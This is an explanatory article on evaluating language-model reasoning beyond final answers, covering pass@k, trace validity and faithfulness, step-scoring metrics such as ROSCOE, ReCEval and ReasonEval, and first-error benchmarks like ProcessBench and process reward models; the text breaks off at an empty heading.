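# Process-level and diagnostic evaluation of reasoning in language models

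## What a final answer can and cannot show

Process-level evaluation of a language model examines the reasoning that the model writes on its way to an answer. Diagnostic evaluation is less direct. The tester alters the problem or the reasoning, or chooses the next question based on the last answer, and looks at how the model's answers change. Both add to the usual method of measuring reasoning, in which a tester gives a model a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark, and counts the final answers that match a key. GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) are well-known benchmarks of this kind. The count measures how often a model is right, but it is an imperfect measure of reasoning because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong answer despite good reasoning.

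### Traces, steps and scores

Most current models write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. To score a trace in parts, researchers first divide it into *steps*, usually by a crude rule that starts a new step at every sentence or every blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that the layout of a trace depends heavily on the text used to train the model. One model's step may contain a single subtraction while another's contains a whole paragraph of algebra, so counts of bad steps are hard to compare between models.

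*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of problems whose final answer matches the reference, whatever the trace contains. A model draws its words partly at random, though, and can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Pass@k* allows for this: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

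pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen answers include no correct one. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is about 78%. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.8⁵, uses the observed success rate of 0.2 and gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased and is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists conditions for their own formula, including independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

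The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three problems. One set of solve probabilities is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. At k = 20, the first averages 67% and the second 84%, because twenty attempts hardly help with a problem that has a solve probability of 0.001.

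Pass@k also gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the k attempts. Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, produced a working program on the first attempt for 37.7% of the problems that Chen and colleagues set, and at least one working program in 100 attempts for 77.5%. When they selected one of the 100 programs by the model's highest average log-probability, without running the tests, the selected program worked for 44.5% of the problems. Luck can also raise pass@k on multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

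### Competence and performance

The gap between 37.7% and 77.5% suggests that a model may be able to do more than it usually does. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows this distinction from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work and concludes that neither one pass nor one failure establishes whether a model has a capacity. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) treat a score as reflecting both a model's underlying knowledge and its ability to interpret and carry out the task, so an awkward answer format can lower the score. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), comparisons with people are misleading when the people get helpful context that the models do not.

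Katzir objects that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models. In his view, a model's behavior directly reflects its competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) cites this objection and responds by tying competence to something measurable, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, rather than to what it writes when prompted. The objection is still somewhat useful as a reminder that anyone who claims a model could have solved a problem it got wrong needs a second measurement that shows the ability.

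### Validity and faithfulness

A step is *valid* if it is free of error and follows from what came before it. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that many authors instead use "faithful" for a text that agrees with the problem and with its own earlier steps, which is close to validity.

A reasoning trace can be valid without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model asked to reduce 16/64 recalls the answer, 1/4, from training, but writes that it divided the top and bottom by 16. The trace is valid because the arithmetic is correct, but unfaithful because the model didn't get its answer that way. If the model instead crosses out the 6 in both numbers to get 1/4 and reports doing so, the trace is faithful but invalid. A reader who knows arithmetic can check validity by reading the trace, but checking faithfulness requires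 an experiment, such as changing a step to see whether the answer changes.

### Four cases

Setting the answer against the reasoning gives four cases. "Sound" in the table means that every step of the trace is valid.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 16/64: divides both numbers by 16, answers 1/4 | 16/64: crosses out the sixes, answers 1/4 |
| **Wrong answer** | 36/84: divides both numbers by 12 to get 3 and 7, answers 3/8 | 13/34: crosses out the threes, answers 1/4 |

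Final-answer accuracy measures whether an answer is right but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Process and diagnostic tests look for right answers reached through unsound reasoning, known as *false positives*, and wrong answers reached despite sound reasoning.

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is an old arithmetic curiosity that gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. People miss the error too. The foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) recounts how Haim Shapira reduced 16/64 this way while teaching probability to engineering students, and no student commented for more than a minute and a half. Apart from trivial cases, the trick works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A benchmark made of those four would give the crossing-out rule a perfect score. A grader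 could catch the error by reading the step, which is invalid whatever answer it yields. Changing the problem would also expose it, without any need to read the trace. The same rule turns 13/34 into 1/4, but 13/34 is already in lowest terms.

Real false positives tend to be messier. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly gets 6 a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies by 2 to get the correct answer of 12. Their experiment also shows that models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ in how often their reasoning is wrong. They trained one model on final answers alone and another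 on full worked solutions, and the models answered 23.5% and 22.3% of problems incorrectly. Among the correct answers, human raters found reasoning mistakes in 19.8% for the model trained on answers and 11.4% for the other.

A wrong final answer can also hide mostly correct work. Asked to reduce 36/84, the model found the common divisor and did both divisions correctly, but wrote 3/8 instead of 3/7. Grading only the final answer gives it the same zero as a model that has no idea how to reduce a fraction. Whether its reasoning counts as sound depends on whether the final answer is part of the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues count the line with the final answer as a step, so under their convention the last step is wrong. A single wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model made a one-time slip or has a persistent problem with sevenths. Sampling the problem again, or asking the model to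 reduce 48/112 (which is also 3/7), would help distinguish the two.

### The case for examining the process

*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), makes the fullest argument that final answers are the wrong thing to measure. It distinguishes three ways of getting a question right. *Memorization* is recalling a stretch of text nearly word for word, and it fails once the wording changes much. The guide uses *comprehension* in a rather special sense, to mean association that survives rewording. For example, one question asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and linking "people" to the option "populated areas" is enough to answer it. The guide defines *reasoning* as search, meaning a chain of intermediate states in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what has been found so far.

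Reducing a fraction fits the definition of search well. Dividing the numerator and denominator of 36/84 by 2 gives 18/42, dividing by 2 again gives 9/21, and dividing by 3 gives 3/7. The process stops there because 3 and 7 share no divisor greater than 1. The divisors and the number of steps depend on the fraction. A model that has memorized 36/84 = 3/7 skips these steps and gets the same credit for its final answer.

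Two further arguments support the guide's conclusion, the first from complexity theory. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. Writing intermediate text, or a trace, lets the model store partial results and continue from them. Nwadike and colleagues infer that the trace is the natural place to look for reasoning. The second argument, a practical one, is that an accuracy figure gives a developer little help in finding out why a model failed a given problem. Nwadike and colleagues therefore rank claims by evidence, placing results that report only outcomes at Level 0, those with an unchecked trace at Level 1, and those with verified steps at Level 2.

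The complexity argument shows that models need to write out intermediate steps for long computations, but not that those steps mean what a human reader takes them to mean. The guide concedes that traces may be unfaithful, but treats this as a reason to measure and improve faithfulness rather than give up on traces. The threefold distinction is less convincing when Nwadike and colleagues use it to classify questions. They present a logic puzzle as one that memory and association alone cannot answer, yet they also explain how leaked test items turn a reasoning test into a memory test. Whether a question requires reasoning therefore depends on what the model has seen before. This makes benchmark labels unreliable and is a good reason to examine how a particular model reached a particular answer.

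### The case for scoring answers alone

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) favor process evaluation, but in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* they call outcome scoring simple, objective and comparable across models. Outcome scoring also takes less labor, as in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics competitions. A program extracts final answers and compares them, with some checks for parsing failures, while proofs require experts to draw up a marking scheme and two of them to grade every solution independently. The same value can be written in many forms, which complicates the comparison of final answers, but *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a language model told to compare answers with a key performed almost identically to human graders.

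A person or a model has to judge whether reasoning is sound, and human raters disagree. The 19.8% that Uesato and colleagues report is an average over raters. The figure is 7.9% if both raters must see a mistake for it to count, and 31.7% if one is enough. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models are more likely to accept flawed reasoning when the answer is correct, an effect that is much weaker in people. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that automatic judges grade university-level proofs too generously.

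Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites a model's solution as separate steps, has other models judge each one, and certifies the answer or declines. The system used 44,761 output tokens (word fragments) per GPQA problem, against 5,284 for one ordinary attempt. In the strongest set-up it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key. Taking a vote among eight attempts, with a similar number of output tokens and the same share of problems answered, gave 82.9%, a difference too small to be conclusive on 100 problems. Outside model judges accepted 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified arguments, but no human checked how many of the rejections were correct. Two pairs of openly available judges agreed barely more than chance would predict, though the agreement statistic was bound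 to be low because they accepted so many arguments.

Some evidence also suggests that the final answer is, on average, a fair proxy for the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) scores traces by their similarity to a reference chain of reasoning, ignoring the answers. Across models, these scores correlate at 0.83 to 0.88 with accuracy on three standard benchmarks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a score for giving the right reason on every answer choice of a law-school admission question averaged 0.89 when the final answer was correct and 0.47 when it was not. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that answer and reasoning very rarely disagreed on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the judge was a language model that had the reference solution and may have favored traces with correct answers. By contrast, *Measuring Reasoning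 Quality in LLMs* (2026) found no significant correlation (−0.083) between correctness and the logical coherence of neighboring steps. That kind of coherence may be easy to achieve, though, since one small model scored 0.974 on it and 0.524 on correctness.

Final answers are therefore often enough for ranking models. But a correlation across models does not show that any single solution is sound, and some users depend on a single solution. Uesato and colleagues recommend judging by outcomes when the outcome is easy to check and is all that anyone wants. They give teaching as a contrary case. An answer key lets a tutoring program discard worked solutions that end in a wrong answer, but not the solution that crosses out the sixes, because its answer is right. A student who learns from that solution will get 13/34 wrong.

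## Scoring written reasoning step by step

Grading traces by hand is slow. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, report that experts took about 62 hours to grade traces on their 500 medical questions, while a language model working from the experts' notes took 52 minutes. Automatic methods usually cut a trace into steps, score each step on some criterion, and combine the scores into one number, which depends on the choices made at each stage.

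### Steps and totals

The usual rule of one step per sentence seems to work reasonably well. In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) planted errors in human-written explanations and measured how well their scores separated the flawed explanations from the sound ones. They used Somers' D, which is the share of flawed-and-sound pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For one type of planted error, a swap, D was 0.38 with one step per sentence, 0.28 with one step per claim, and 0.13 with the whole explanation as a single step, which leaves only the final conclusion to check.

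A tester can combine the step scores by taking their mean, minimum or product. If nine steps score 0.99 and a tenth scores 0.30, the mean is 0.92, the minimum is 0.30 and the product is 0.27. The mean is suitable only if good steps can make up for a bad one, which is rarely true in mathematics. Prasad and colleagues use the minimum because they consider a chain only as good as its worst step. However, one mistakenly low score lowers the minimum as much as a real error does, and a longer trace has more chances of containing such a score.

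The product of the step scores is the probability that the whole trace is sound, if each score is an accurate probability and errors in different steps are independent. Independence is unlikely, since a wrong number tends to cause errors in later steps. The product also falls as the trace gets longer, so twenty steps scored at 0.95 give 0.36, although no single step looks bad. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect of length.

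### Four criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many things graders look for into four criteria. The table applies them to a model reducing 36/84.

| Criterion | What a step must do | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Agree with the problem and any documents supplied with it | "The fraction is 36/48." |
| Validity | Contain no error and follow from earlier steps | "84 divided by 12 is 8." |
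| Coherence | Rely only on things that earlier steps have supplied | "Dividing both by this divisor gives 3/7," before any divisor has come up |
| Utility | Help to reach the right answer | "36 is a perfect square." |

The incoherent step in the table is still valid because 3/7 follows from the problem. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. For example, Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one set of annotations marks as necessary and another as unnecessary.

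The number of invalid steps in a trace depends on whether a grader counts a mistake once or again in every step that inherits it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives its grader a worked example about finding 15% of 80. The second step wrongly multiplies 0.15 by 80 to get 120, and the third concludes that the answer is 120. The example marks both steps as invalid, but a grader who checked only whether each step follows from the previous one would accept the third.

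An evaluator built for one criterion doesn't always work for another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for the same evaluators on two criteria at a time. On commonsense questions, evaluators' performance on groundedness was only weakly related to their performance on validity. One model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models on validity. Performance on validity and coherence was closely related on *PRMBench* (2025), a test of step graders that sorts errors in math solutions into classes. The relationship between validity and utility was weaker (R² = 0.69). Process reward models, which are trained to score each step, were much worse at finding invalid steps when their training data measured utility rather than validity.

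These comparisons are across evaluators, so a high correlation may partly reflect that some models are better at everything. The weak results are more informative because they suggest that a grader built to predict right answers may not be able to find bad steps.

### Comparing sentences

ROSCOE, a set of 18 scores from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, was an early attempt to grade traces without a reference solution. Many of its scores compare sentences by their *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For each step h, ROSCOE finds the most similar sentence s in the problem and rescales their cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1:

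alignment(h) = (1 + max cos(h, s)) / 2

If the best match has a cosine of 0.6, the step scores 0.8. Golovneva and colleagues call the average score over all steps "faithfulness", though it is closer to groundedness. Other scores use embeddings to find steps that repeat earlier ones. ROSCOE also uses an inference model, a classifier that labels one sentence as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither, to look for steps that contradict each other or the problem.

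ROSCOE detects planted errors better than real ones. On competition mathematics with planted errors, its whole-sentence similarity scores reached a D of 0.92. On model-written traces in which experts had marked errors, D was 0.51 for GSM8K and ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 for four other datasets. These latter figures still overstate typical performance, because each is the highest over several types of error. The scores also need recalibrating for every dataset. A threshold of about 0.95 would catch repetition in one set of explanations but flag almost everything in another, including unaltered explanations.

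Sentence similarity is a poor way to check a calculation, because "84 divided by 12 is 7" and "84 divided by 12 is 8" are nearly the same sentence.

### Entailment and information

Prasad and colleagues' ReCEval splits each sentence into claims, treats one as the conclusion and the rest as premises, and uses an inference model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. It also checks whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or any earlier conclusion.

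To find steps that are correct but useless, ReCEval measures how much a step helps a model predict the answer:

information gain = −log g′(a | q) + log g(a | q, t)

Here a is the answer, q is the question together with the steps so far, and t is the new step. g′(a | q) is the probability a model gives the answer without the new step, and g(a | q, t) is the probability a model gives it with the step. If the step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain in base-2 logarithms is 2.32 − 0.32, or 2 bits. A step that leaves the probability unchanged adds nothing, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 subtracts 1 bit.

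Prasad and colleagues measure how much each step raises the likelihood of the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A step that makes a wrong answer more likely therefore counts as informative, and so would a first step that just gave the answer. This is why ReCEval also needs its correctness scores.

Good explanations don't always gain information at every step. In the test data, 73% of the human-written explanations did, compared with 35% to 39% of those with an added step that was repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant. The difference is large enough to be useful, but taking the minimum over steps penalizes the other 27% of human-written explanations, which have at least one step with no positive gain.

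ReCEval and ROSCOE agreed modestly with human ratings of overall quality on GSM8K. ReCEval had a D of 0.36, and the best ROSCOE score had 0.28. Ignoring ties, a D of 0.36 means that the metric and the raters put about 68 out of 100 pairs in the same order. ReCEval was worse than ROSCOE at detecting arithmetic errors (0.32 against 0.44), a task that Prasad and colleagues suggest leaving to a calculator.

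### Learning from human labels

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ReasonEval in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. They trained language models on about 800,000 labels that people had given to individual steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. Each model gives three probabilities for a step: that it is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is incorrect. Validity is the sum of the first two, and redundancy is the second. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.3. A whole solution gets the validity of its least valid step and the redundancy of its most redundant one.

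The main test by Xia and colleagues contains 159 solutions that all reach the correct final answer, though 83 of them include a wrong step. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen sound solution above a randomly chosen flawed one. Guessing gives 50%. The best version of ReasonEval reached 90.8%, while two ROSCOE scores got 57.5% and 49.6%. At least for these solutions, embedding similarity is almost no help in judging whether the reasoning is right.

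Redundancy was much harder to detect, and no version of ReasonEval scored above 66% on it, partly because people disagree about what counts as redundant. One family of models tended to get high redundancy scores because its solutions often began by restating the problem, which many teachers encourage.

Xia and colleagues also compared ways of combining step scores. They report that for validity, the minimum beats both the arithmetic and the geometric mean by a large margin, but the columns in the supporting table appear to be mixed up. The figures for the minimum are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for locating single bad steps, and the figures for the arithmetic mean are identical to those for a different definition of validity. The whole-solution figures for the minimum in the main results show a smaller advantage over the geometric mean. The minimum leads by 0.5 to 6 points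 for six of the seven graders and trails slightly for the other. For redundancy, averaging worked slightly better than taking the extreme value, probably because it smooths out noisy scores.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses ReasonEval to check whether a method for shortening traces keeps their steps valid. However, the traces of current reasoning models differ from the solutions ReasonEval was trained on. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were not designed for traces with hesitation and backtracking. A wrong step still gets a low validity score when the model corrects it, so taking the minimum over steps gives the whole trace a low score.

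### Reference solutions and expert lists

A tester who has a reference solution can compare the trace with it, as several ROSCOE scores do. The Redundancy score is the alignment of the trace step that least resembles any step in the reference, and the Missing Step score is the alignment of the reference step that least resembles any step in the trace. Both can penalize a valid alternative. Suppose the reference simplifies 36/84 by dividing both numbers by their greatest common divisor, 12. Another solution writes 36 as 2·2·3·3 and 84 as 2·2·3·7, then cancels the shared factors. The factorizations resemble nothing in the reference, and the sentence about the greatest common divisor resembles nothing in the trace, so both scores fall. A copy of the reference with one wrong digit would lose very little on either score. Prasad and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both note that a problem can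 have several good solutions, and give this as a reason not to depend on a single reference.

A rubric is less rigid, because it lists the points a solution must contain without prescribing their wording. For Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, MedThink-Bench, two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps behind each answer and a third settled disagreements. A judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) reads the whole trace and checks whether it supports each expert step in turn. The score is the share of expert steps that the trace supports, so a trace that supports three out of four gets 0.75. The trace can be longer or shorter than the expert version and cover the points in any order.

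When the judge had the expert steps, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with those of human experts, depending on the model under test. For measures of text similarity, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. Some of the judge's agreement with the experts follows from the design, since the experts also scored traces by the share of necessary steps they contained. Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps each question required, and its correlation with the experts fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It gave all twelve models scores between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

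Models ranked very differently on the rubric than on final-answer accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69%. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model, answered 38% correctly but had the highest reasoning score of the twelve models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to wrong answers with partly valid reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning, and they found examples of both.

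Another possible explanation is that the score measures only coverage. A model loses marks for leaving out a step, even one it needed no help with, but not for adding a false statement, so the score favors models that write a lot. One of the judge's errors was to give credit for a tentative idea that the model later rejected. An expert list can also be too narrow. The solution by prime factors would lose a point that required the greatest common divisor, unless the list's author had thought of that solution.

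### Using the model's own confidence

A model can write many different traces for the same problem, and a simple average weights them all equally. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the most confident traces matter most, because systems that sample several answers often pick one by confidence. They drew 16 traces per problem from nine openly available models on six benchmarks, and measured each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least probable tenth of tokens. They then kept the most confident 10% of traces for each model and benchmark, and had a judge rate a sample of 50 on faithfulness (meaning internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality, using a scale of 1 to 5. The final score is the average rating rescaled to 0 to 100.

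Two models that both solved 63.6% of a set of competition problems differed by 16.5 points on this score. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B fell from first place on accuracy to seventh on this score, while a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rose from eighth to second. Much of this reversal seems to come from selecting confident traces rather than from grading their reasoning, because the smaller model already leads in accuracy on those same traces, 70.2% to 64.5%.

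Phi-4-Reasoning is a better example of what the grading adds. Its most confident traces had the highest accuracy of any model's, 79.3%, but a reasoning score of only 69.7. Many of them reached a correct answer and then repeated themselves at length. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raised the confidence measure while lowering the reasoning score. It is debatable whether this is bad reasoning or just bad writing, since the solution at the start of the trace may be sound.

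Pathak and colleagues checked the judge against ten people, who marked 500 traces between them. The judge came within one point of the human mark 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Two graders choosing uniformly at random among five marks would be within one point 52% of the time, so the 78% is less impressive than it sounds. Only one person marked each trace, so the study did not measure how closely people agree with each other.

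The judge also did not separate the criteria well. Across models and benchmarks, its scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, though factuality was more independent. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria.

One trace shows why self-correction is difficult to score. The problem is to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. The model first lists some factors and gets 4, flags this as possibly wrong, finds 12 from the prime factorizations, checks it by other means and correctly answers 23. The judge gave the trace 2 out of 5 on every criterion. The trace is repetitive and contains a false step, but if reasoning is search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, then detecting an error and trying another method is part of reasoning well.

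*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reasoning without a judge. It takes the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token as it writes and averages them over each step. It then measures how much this average differs between consecutive steps, or between each step and the final one. A small classifier uses these differences to predict whether the final answer is correct. On 500 competition problems, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.88, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. On medical questions, no version scored above 0.70, and correct and incorrect traces looked much the same.

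Freja and colleagues conclude that EvalQReason is stronger than ReasonEval by comparing their score of 0.88 with ReasonEval's best F1 score of 0.796, but the two scores come from different tasks. ReasonEval had to find flawed reasoning among solutions that all had correct answers, whereas EvalQReason had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using classifiers trained on the answer key. No human graded the individual steps, so EvalQReason's agreement with human graders is unknown. It might help to flag doubtful answers when there is no key. But its training would have counted the solution that crosses out the sixes as a success, so there is no reason to expect EvalQReason to flag it.

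## Finding the first wrong step

A single score for a trace doesn't show where the mistake is. In some tests, a grader instead gets a solution split into numbered steps and must identify the first wrong step, if there is one. The answer is a number, so testers can score graders against an answer key. The graders are either judges or *process reward models*, which developers train to score every step. Developers use these scores to choose among a model's solutions or to reward good steps during training.

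### Why only the first error

Graders can disagree about steps that build on a mistake, as in the earlier example of 15% of 80, but they can still agree on where the first mistake occurred. The task in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is therefore to find only the first error.

In one solution from their benchmark, the model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. It subtracts a full turn and correctly gets cos 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos(−28°). The next step validly replaces this with cos 28°, and the model answers 28 instead of 152. The key lists only the step with the false rule.

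Asking only for the first error loses some information. A solution with one wrong step can get the same label as a solution with ten, and the label doesn't show whether the model later corrected the error.

### How ProcessBench works

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks to make the steps comparable.

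People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. Because they found this hard, Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Even among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous on only 66.7% of those from GSM8K and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. The discarded solutions were probably harder to grade, so scores on ProcessBench may overstate how well a grader would do on unfiltered work.

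The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the grader names the first wrong step exactly, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. This F1 score is not the same as EvalQReason's. A grader with 60% on faulty solutions and 90% on sound ones gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 75%. The difference matters most when the two shares are far apart. A grader that approves everything averages 50% but has an F1 of 0.

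### Two ways to label a step

A process reward model usually learns from solutions with a label on each step. The more direct of the two main ways to get these labels is to pay people to read the steps, which is slow and expensive. Lightman and colleagues released the best-known collection, PRM800K, in 2023. It marks steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or wrong, and it also supplied the training labels for ReasonEval.

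Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, needs no one to read anything. It takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach the known answer:

label = completions with the right answer / completions sampled

With a *soft* label, a step gets 0.75 if six out of eight completions succeed. A *hard* label is either 0 or 1. In the version that worked best in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a step gets 1 if at least one completion succeeds.

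This number estimates the chance of success from that point on, so of the four criteria it measures utility rather than validity. Suppose a model crosses out the sixes in 16/64 and writes 1/4. Nearly every completion will then give 1/4 as the answer, so the invalid step gets a label close to 1. But if a valid step leads to a calculation that is too hard for the model doing the completions, all eight may fail and the step gets 0.

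Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They evaluated each version on ProcessBench and on *best-of-8*, in which the grader picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
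| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A judge (the same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best results at locating errors, with the fewest solutions. But PRM800K, the human-labelled set, also differs from the others in its problems and in the model that wrote its solutions, so its lead may not come entirely from the labels. The two middle rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their labels. The judge's labels beat the sampled ones by 6.4 points.

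The advantage of human labels depends on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the model trained on the new sampled labels did better than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH it did much worse, 19.8 to 44.3. We would expect roughly this pattern if sampling fails when faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, since ProcessBench has few such solutions to GSM8K problems and many to olympiad problems.

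The most direct evidence comes from the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sources, and the model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly released process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these models seem to be largely grading answers.

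This also affects how a tester should combine step scores. A score learned from sampled labels already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying these scores counts the same uncertainty more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that, for models trained on such labels, picking answers by the last step's score alone worked better than using the minimum or the product of the step scores.

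Sampling still has uses. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. A measure of usefulness may also be the right thing to learn for someone who only wants to pick a correct answer. The new sampled labels had the highest best-of-8 score in the table, although a simple majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better, at 66.2%.

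### The highest scores, and graders trained without labels

Zhang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter process reward model on examples where sampling and a judge agreed, and it averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench. The highest score they reported, in January 2025, was 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini. This general reasoning model had no special training as a grader, but it could reason at length about a step before judging it, whereas the usual process reward model scores a step immediately. Models have improved greatly since o1-mini, so ProcessBench probably no longer separates the strongest ones.

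Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, showed that a grader can learn without step labels or an answer key. Their method inserts a plus sign after each step that is supposedly correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error. It then reads off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for an error at step j is

score(j) = log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1) + log p⁻(j)

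where p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. Suppose a solution has three steps with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. An error at step 2 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An error at step 1 has 0.10, an error at step 3 has 0.07, and no error at all has 0.29, so step 2 is the best guess.

Gadetsky and colleagues applied this to many solutions strung together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. In this setup, giving every solution the same error position could raise the score regardless of where the errors were, so they had to correct for that. They then trained the model to predict the positions that scored well.

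The resulting grader had F1 scores of 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Its average of about 48 is higher than the 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately, but lower than the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with a model that was smaller but specialized in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their grader may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, but argue that this matters little in practice. It averaged 60.1% on best-of-8, while the nine supervised graders they compared it with ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. The narrow range may mean that the graders are equally useful, or that best-of-8 is a poor way to tell them apart.

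### Kinds of error

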